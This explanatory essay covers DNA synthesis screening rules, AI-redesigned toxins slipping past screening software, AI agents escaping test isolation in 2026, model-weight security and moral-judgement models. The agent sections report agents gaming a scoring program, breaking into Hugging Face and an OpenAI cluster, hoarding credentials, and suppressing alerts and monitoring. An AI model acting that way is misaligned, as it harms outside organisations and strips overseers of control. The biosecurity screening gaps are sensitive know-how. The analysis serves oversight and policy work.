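Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes screening from the point of view of someone who runs a DNA supplier. The company checks the customer, and software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They don't reject an order because of a match alone, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

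People have to review the matches because nearly all orders are harmless. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, one of them dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff then have to review about 10,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. More sensitive software catches more threats but usually raises more false alarms, which cost money and delay research.

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Suppliers began to organise screening after that, and in 2009 five large ones founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a shared screening protocol. Its members include IDT and Twist Bioscience, another large American supplier. Two non-profits help companies that can't afford to develop their own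 software. IBBIS, in Geneva, offers a free tool called the Common Mechanism, and the Swiss foundation SecureDNA offers free screening that keeps customers' orders encrypted.

The consortium has long claimed that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but most companies could still be doing no screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Still, a customer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so the number of companies that screen matters more than their share of the market.

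### What the law required at the end of 2026

No US law requires every supplier to screen orders. The federal government has instead put conditions on its research money, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to do so. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to require the scientists they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen.

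On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but it missed the deadline. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned companies in October 2026 that the old framework's stricter second stage would still begin on the 13th, although the promised guidance had not appeared. The replacement came on 5 November, 15 months late.

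| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest order to be screened | 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the supplier itself | The standards agency NIST tests the screening tools; the health department lists approved suppliers |
| Machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Covers their sale | Also requires new machines to refuse unapproved jobs |
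| Privately funded buyers | Not covered | Not covered |

The US government can immediately cut off an institution's funding and keep it ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers violates the new DNA screening policy, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. Suppliers must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so most of its requirements were not yet in force at the end of 2026.

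Trump's order had also aimed to cover research without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of the work on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The November policy encourages suppliers to screen orders for such research but doesn't require it. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in 2027, but sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills then because bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

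The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states must first agree on such a law, which usually takes well over a year, so screening was probably still voluntary in the European Union at the end of 2026. Under Britain's voluntary guidance of October 2024, suppliers should check orders and customers, and buyers should choose suppliers that do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

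### The gaps

Suppliers that skip screening save money and deliver faster. Gammack complains that they may also win the orders that careful companies turn down, and calls the present arrangement largely an "honor system". The new policy partly reverses this incentive, because federally funded customers can buy only from approved suppliers. A company that sells only to private buyers still has little reason to change.

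Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on preventing pandemics, aims by 2030 to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a malicious customer who chose a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If suppliers refused such orders without reporting them, the customer could keep trying and would have a 63% chance of success within three attempts. If the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped the customer, the chance would stay at 28%. Reporting is therefore almost as important as refusing, and the American policy requires both.

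The calculation also assumes that the customer doesn't know which suppliers screen. Sentinel and IFP both want to preserve that uncertainty. The American policy partly undermines it, because the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers so that scientists know where to buy. A supplier missing from the list may still screen, particularly if it is foreign, but the list narrows the search for one that doesn't. The government can hardly make scientists use approved suppliers without naming them, so the best remedy is to get more suppliers onto the list.

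Screening at large companies has also failed in practice. In 2023, as a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, harmless by themselves, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes plans for wider tests in 2024 and 2025, which would cover how suppliers check sequences, check customers, and follow up on suspicious orders.

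Splitting an order between companies can hide its purpose, since each supplier sees only its own part. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticises the November policy for leaving out very short pieces. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to look for short sequences that a customer could combine into a dangerous one, but a supplier can't see what its competitors have sold. A screening service used by many suppliers could compare their orders, but customers would have to trust it with commercially valuable designs, which is one reason encrypted screening is useful.

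Benchtop synthesisers let customers print DNA in their own laboratories without going through a supplier. The new policy requires each new machine to check with an approved screening tool before it prints, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. This is one of the few problems in the field that a capable newcomer could take over entirely, which is what the 2022 commenter was hoping to find.

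The policy also depends on NIST doing a lot of work quickly. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that the agency will have enough money. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI tools for protein design can produce sequences that look unfamiliar but may do the same thing as a known toxin. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began investigating this problem before a workshop on AI safety in October 2023. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin, and that virtually all the redesigned sequences passed when four DNA companies checked them.

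The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science two years later. The team included employees of IDT, Twist and several makers of screening software. They tested four screening tools on redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 versions in all according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The tools recognised the original proteins almost perfectly but were much worse at recognising the new versions, and the weakest tool missed more than three-quarters of these.

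The software makers then repaired their tools. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the sequences the researchers considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec. These were the ones that computer models rated most likely to work like the original. On average, the tools caught only about 72% of all the redesigned sequences, though many of those would probably be useless to an attacker.

Nobody in this study made any of the proteins. Computer models predicted which ones would keep their shape, but a protein with the right predicted shape may do nothing in a living body, so the study doesn't show how many of the 3% that got through would work as weapons. The study also covered toxins and other single proteins, and designing those is very different from designing a virus that spreads between people. It tested only the screening software, so a customer whose sequence the software missed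 might still have failed the identity check.

The repairs also leave a harder problem unsolved, which is detecting harmful proteins unlike anything in nature. A tool can learn to recognise disguised versions of known toxins, but it has nothing to compare these proteins with. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge. According to Ram, the second stage of the 2024 framework was supposed to move screening towards checking what a sequence does rather than what it resembles.

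### Publishing the finding without the recipe

In October 2023 Horvitz's team showed a paper on their early results to Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council. McKelvey advised them not to distribute it. The team instead worked privately with suppliers and software makers, and described the problem publicly only after fixes were available.

The published study leaves out the redesigned sequences and some of the computer code. IBBIS holds this material, sorted by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want it have to give their identity, institution and purpose. Experts review each application, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the data. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the system permanently. The journal Science normally expects authors to share their data with any reader, but it accepted this arrangement. Microsoft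 believes no other leading journal had formally accepted one like it before.

An earlier dispute shows why such a system is useful. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked Science and Nature to leave key details out of two papers about bird flu that could spread between ferrets, but nobody had a workable way to give those details to the health researchers who needed them. In 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both journals published the work in full. An archive like the one at IBBIS lets editors leave such details out of a paper and still make them available to researchers who need them.

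Restricting the data makes the study harder to verify, because outsiders need permission to check the 97% figure. IBBIS, which controls access, isn't neutral, because it distributes its own screening tool, and Tessa Alexanian, who spent years building that tool, co-wrote the study. Reviewers from outside IBBIS should therefore help decide who gets access. The restrictions can't stop skilled people from repeating the work, but they do prevent less skilled people from simply getting a finished list.

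### Whether screening could do harm

Publishing the weakness told potential attackers that it existed. That information was already out of date for suppliers using the repaired tools, but some suppliers used other software or installed updates late, and they remained exposed. The study probably did more good than harm, because AI tools for protein design were already widely available and the study gave software makers more reason to improve their screening. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a weakness that nobody can repair than for the results of most AI safety tests.

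False assurance is a more serious concern. Politicians could take "97%" to mean the problem is solved and neglect other defences. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any epidemic, natural or deliberate. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has championed screening for years, now write that checking gene-length orders is not enough alone. They add that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless suppliers update them, and say they would move their money elsewhere if screening became much less effective.

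AI companies could also rely on screening too heavily. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory (reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). The request is sensible, but it would place little burden on the signers' companies, because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes. A company could later loosen its models' refusals to help with dangerous biology and justify the change by citing the suppliers as a second line of defence. There is no sign that any company has done so.

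Stricter American rules may also send customers abroad. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and recommends adding screening to the US-China AI talks, since neither country has a strong reason to object. Displacement does less harm here than in a race to build AI. A malicious customer who moves to a careless foreign supplier is usually no more dangerous than if American suppliers had never screened. The exception is a customer who would otherwise have bought from a company that kept records, which investigators could have used to trace them. Slow checks may also drive away honest customers, reducing revenue for the suppliers that screen. Sentinel's goals for 2030 therefore include cheap and easy access for legitimate buyers as well as catching dangerous ones.

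## Securing computers and model weights against AI agents and thieves

The 2022 LessWrong commenter gave DNA suppliers and Amazon as examples of companies whose resources a hostile AI might try to use. An AI that took over computers that Amazon rents out could run copies of itself on them. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems several times. As far as anyone knows, none was trying to set itself up independently.

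### What happened in 2026

The most serious case began with a test in July, when OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents try to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, so those that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Each was supposed to work alone and offline, but they found that they could message one another and reach the internet through a shared server that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

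80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that within four hours the agents had found a way to get the right answer to any task. But they believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had got it, and they spent days trying to fool it. While looking for a way to do so, about 700 of them turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. The attack didn't improve their scores, because the scoring program never checked how they had got their answers.

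Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on 13 July. During the following week, agents in a separate test found access keys that the first group had left behind and became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster, which finally set off an alarm on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

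Other cases soon came out. In May and June, OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a small German programming wiki, using it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI agents also got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. 80,000 Hours says neither incident did significant damage.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude broke into real organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Claude mistook their systems for part of the exercise. An outside company that ran the tests had left open a route to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its own 122 runs. Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its AI systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

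TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, distinguishes between models that broke through their isolation and models whose isolation was already faulty. Claude's break-ins are mainly evidence of careless test design. OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out, so their escapes are better evidence of what a determined AI could do.

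### What the agents were after

OpenAI's agents collected passwords, servers and administrator rights, and shared them. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for anything the group might find useful. Theorists have long predicted such behaviour, because access and computing power help with almost any goal. An AI could therefore take over a company's computers as a means to some other goal.

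But these agents got their goal from a test, and most of what they did makes sense as an attempt to pass it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights or to keep running after the test. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. The hostile AI in the 2022 question would keep its resources after the task was over. We can't tell from the July attack whether these agents would have done so, because most of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July and nobody knows why.

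Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a more dramatic account in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI". 80,000 Hours attributes the later intrusion to different agents, and OpenAI describes it as access to one research cluster. The available accounts do not support Russell's version, but it is hard to rule out because no outsider has published an investigation of the later intrusion.

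Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several large computer failures in November 2026 led to speculation about AI. The US homeland security secretary said a contact believed AI could be responsible, but he himself was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The causes were apparently a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

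### Checking and watching people who rent computers

Identity checks would make it harder for an AI to rent computers under a false name. The cloud company would verify who a customer is and who is paying, as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies run these checks on foreign customers. The rule would also have required them to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

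The department had not finished the rule when Joe Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. An order from his first term still called for the identity checks, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips applies only to customers based in China.

Identity checks would not have stopped the July attack. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and took over an application that a genuine customer was running at another cloud company, Modal. An AI could also pay someone to open an account. The checks are more useful after an attack, when investigators need to find out who rented a computer. They also make it slower and more expensive to open hundreds of accounts.

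Cloud companies can also monitor how customers use the computers they rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already look for hijacked accounts and secret cryptocurrency mining, partly because victims refuse to pay the bills. A runaway AI would be harder to notice, because a stolen language model running on rented chips looks much like a company serving a chatbot when viewed from outside. Clearer signs would be an account that suddenly rents far more computing power than usual, or one that tries passwords on other people's systems.

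Each provider sees only its own part of an attack. OpenAI's agents used machines at OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face, and nobody was responsible for combining what each company saw. Banks must report suspicious payments to a government office that can compare them, but cloud companies have no equivalent duty to report signs of a runaway AI, and no agreed list of signs to look for.

### Isolating the tests

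The most obvious way to contain a dangerous test is to run it on computers disconnected from everything else. Companies avoid this because agents often need to download software, and because running tens of thousands of them takes a large shared system. Companies could copy the necessary software onto an isolated network beforehand. This would take time and money, but it would remove the route that OpenAI's agents used.

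OpenAI has since separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and from one another. It now also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It did not use this monitoring in the July test, but estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent's discovery had let hundreds of others in.

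Stopping an agent also requires people to act on the alarm. In August OpenAI said that for the most severe alerts, staff should halt the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours, according to the lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Either OpenAI did not count the escape among the most severe alerts, or it missed its own deadline. An automatic stop would have prevented the delay, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

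Agents must also be unable to disable the alarms. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who think better security alone will not prevent further escapes as agents improve. If they are right, isolation would delay escapes, but training that removes models' inclination to cheat would address the cause.

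Developers, the companies they hire and government institutes all run such tests. Nobody inspects a test system before a dangerous model goes into it, and when several organisations share the work, each can assume that another has checked the connections. After its own incidents, Anthropic said, "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." That is a good attitude, but a rule would have settled beforehand who had to check the connections.

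### Using AI to repair flaws

AI can help find and repair the software flaws that break-ins depend on before attackers find them. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which ended in 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43. Newer models find flaws that nobody planted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 in the web browser Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos before its general release.

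A tool that helps Firefox's maintainers find a security flaw can help a thief find it just as easily. Developers therefore give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose a repair is ready as soon as defenders find the flaw, and owners install it at random times, after T weeks on average. If attackers get an equally good tool h weeks after the defenders, a share e^(−h/T) of the computers is still exposed.

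| Head start | Repairs take 4 weeks on average | Repairs take 12 weeks on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% exposed | 100% exposed |
| 4 weeks | 37% | 72% |
| 12 weeks | 5% | 37% |
| 17 weeks | 1% | 24% |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seventeen weeks, so a developer who restricts a closed model can give defenders roughly that much of a head start. The real figures are probably worse, because some repairs take months to write, some hospital and factory equipment never gets them, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. Faster repairs are therefore as valuable as a longer restriction.

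A head start also excludes some defenders. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red, so a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have to use a weaker model. Developers could give such volunteers access, or search the volunteers' programs for flaws and send finished fixes, since a long list of flaws is little help to someone without the time to fix them.

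On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but made no binding commitments. Large software companies maintain their own products, but nobody has a duty to repair abandoned programs that other software still depends on. A few paid engineers could do useful work on these programs without being exceptional researchers.

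### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. In the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in chips. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

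| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for a few days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional who takes easy opportunities | One person for a few weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | Ten experts for months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
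| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND thought developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for Claude Opus 4 that it expected to stop criminal gangs, but not the best state hackers or some sophisticated insiders. These protections are close to level 3, except that level 3 should also protect against dishonest staff. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but outsiders cannot tell from a recommendation what security the company has achieved. OpenAI's 2025 framework used its own standards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, but does not specify a RAND level.

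One of Anthropic's measures was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so a limit gives staff time to notice a theft. If a system lets out one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a terabyte. Another measure requires two people to approve access to the weights, so bribing or deceiving one employee isn't enough to get them. Both measures would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself.

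RAND's scale ranks human attackers, so AI agents don't fit it well. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, seven times the number of experts in RAND's level 4 operation, though they worked for less than a week and often got in one another's way. They also started inside OpenAI's network. Developers who expect their models to misbehave therefore have to guard against them as they would against dishonest employees, but ones who work very fast and around the clock.

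Protecting a model's weights does not prevent people from using the model without permission. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that outsiders got access to Claude Mythos through a supplier's systems on the day of its limited release. They could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut them off, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

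### When security hides accidents

Security gives a company a respectable reason to refuse outsiders access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. But a company trying to reach RAND's higher security levels will want fewer people to have such access.

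These aims conflict less than they seem to, because an investigator can work on the company's premises and leave without the weights. OpenAI admitted three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for six supervised days. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the intrusion into OpenAI itself. The risk of theft is hard to use as a reason for limiting the dates when the investigators are already inside.

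Others can't learn from accidents that companies keep secret. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while making only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK points out that this figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the claims. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen censored messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports, and that every major AI company has the same problem.

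The lawsuit could encourage secrecy, because California relied partly on what OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and companies can avoid having anything to disclose by not searching their old test runs. OpenAI's disclosure had already prompted Anthropic to search its own runs, where it found three break-ins. Lawmakers could preserve this benefit by requiring every developer to search and report, and by punishing concealment more severely than promptly reported accidents.

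Publishing a full account of an AI's escape immediately would be reckless, since it may describe flaws that still exist in other companies' systems. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the product's maker privately, set a deadline for a repair and publish afterwards. Companies could likewise give the regulator the details of an escape immediately and publish them once the flaws are repaired.

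### Secure weights and the race

Better security makes it harder for rivals to steal a developer's models. This helps the developer keep any lead it gains, which gives it more reason to race for one. Better security may also make governments more willing to fund a national AI project, because they could expect to keep the result to themselves.

The effect is probably small for companies, which already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models whose weights are far from perfectly secure. Security also protects little of a company's lead, since competitors can hire away staff, read published research and train their own models on a rival model's answers. The objection is stronger for a government that fears losing a war, because permanent exclusive control of the best AI would matter more to it.

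Weak security can cut short a careful company's attempt to delay a dangerous model. If the company holds back a finished model, the world gains time only until the company releases it, the nearest rival catches up, or a thief who would use it recklessly copies it, whichever comes first. If the company waits 12 weeks and the rival is 10 weeks behind, but a thief copies the model after three, the world gains only three weeks. Theft would also undo much of the effect of restricting chip sales, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

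Postponing training, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem because there are no weights to steal yet. High security is slow and expensive to build, so a law that required RAND's level 4 before a company could train its next model would delay every developer that had not reached that level. During the delay, rivals could not catch up by stealing the next model's weights, and a company that wanted to race would first have to spend money on security.

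## Models of moral judgement, and systems that stop at good enough

The two technical ideas in the 2022 LessWrong list would change how an AI chooses what to do, whereas better security limits what a misbehaving AI can reach. One idea is a model of moral judgement that acts as a conscience for other systems, and the other is to build systems that settle for a good enough result. Researchers had worked on both before 2022. Developers have since largely replaced the first with written principles, and use only mild versions of the second.

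### Predicting people's moral verdicts

Researchers build a model of moral judgement by collecting descriptions of everyday situations, asking people to judge them, and training the model to match their judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset for this purpose called ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other workers judged them again, and the researchers removed examples on which the workers disagreed. ETHICS therefore mostly contains clear cases, such as whether a teacher should let students cheat, and leaves out real dilemmas.

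For well-being, workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant they would be. The model gives each event s a score U(s), and the difference between two scores determines how sure it is that the first event is more pleasant:

chance that s₁ is more pleasant than s₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(s₁) − U(s₂))))

Training adjusts the scores so that the model gives a high probability to the ranking people chose. But one trained model gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a score of 11.5. Under the formula, those scores mean a 98% probability that the smaller prize is better. The model also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The best model of 2020 got 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one, while guessing would have scored 24%.

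Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that such knowledge could eventually steer chatbots or restrain agents that learn by trial and error. The LessWrong commenter later suggested something similar. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger model, Delphi, built from 1.7 million judgements, some of them from ETHICS. Delphi's answers are a few words long and can take context into account. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

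The researchers put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable. The website carried a disclaimer within days.

The final version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a journal more than three years later. It reports that Delphi agreed with people's verdicts on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that general training is not enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. However, the comparison favours Delphi, because its training examples came from the same collection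 as the test. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers showed it some examples first, so unfamiliarity with the kind of answer expected may explain much of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that different groups have human rights, such as poor people's right to own property. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor and homeless people. Extra training on questions that Delphi had got wrong in public cut the rejection rate to 0.7%. Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated white Americans, and Delphi wrongly described eating with the left hand in India as normal.

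Delphi's training data also included judgements that weren't about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, points out that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy and told Mormons not to drink coffee. The first answer is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. A system that relied on Delphi for moral judgements could not distinguish either answer from a moral judgement, such as that murder is wrong.

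### From a separate conscience to written principles

Other researchers used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text games and to make chatbots safer. In their own test, Jiang and colleagues used one model to generate possible sentences for a story and Delphi to pick the most morally positive. Readers rated these stories 12 to 31% higher for moral content than the best alternatives, and the language was just as good.

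An agent that searches hard for a high score may in effect be searching for ways to get past Delphi, which the story-writing model was not doing. Suppose a moral model wrongly approves 7% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 50 harmful plans has a 97% chance of getting at least one approved. If it submits only five, the chance is 30%. A moral model is therefore much safer when the system it supervises does not search too hard, which is the aim of the second technical idea.

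Developers now mostly teach the main model directly. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method that uses a short list of written principles. The model answers harmful requests, then uses a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the developers train it on the improved versions. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles. These choices provide the score for reinforcement learning, so people no longer have to label each answer for harm. OpenAI also trains models to reason about its written safety rules before answering.

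Written principles have two advantages over a collection of verdicts. A large language model learns most everyday moral norms in pretraining, so a developer does not need 1.7 million examples to teach them. People can also read the principles, argue about them and change them. But the model giving feedback can misinterpret a principle, and training then passes the mistake on to the model being trained. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, documents about Claude's constitution helped reduce the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

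Separate models are still used as filters for specific dangers. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that check both what users ask Claude and what it answers. They were trained on examples that a model wrote from lists of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Such filters have probably lasted because a forbidden recipe for a chemical weapon is easier to define than immoral behaviour in general.

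### What a high moral score measures

A model that does well on ETHICS may be safer or simply more intelligent. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Safetywashing*. Their team included Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, who had helped create ETHICS. The researchers combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then compared how 26 chat models ranked on that score and on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

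| Test | What a model has to do | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise ordinary moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams is also about 82%. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They suggest that ETHICS measures whether a model can identify what is right, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring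 each new test.

Later work supports the finding about moral knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Models' rankings on ethics tests matched their rankings on tests of general ability more closely than their rankings on other ethics tests. The overall pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, however, measured something different from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones. How a test was scored also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Tests graded by another AI model tended to agree with each other even when they covered different topics.

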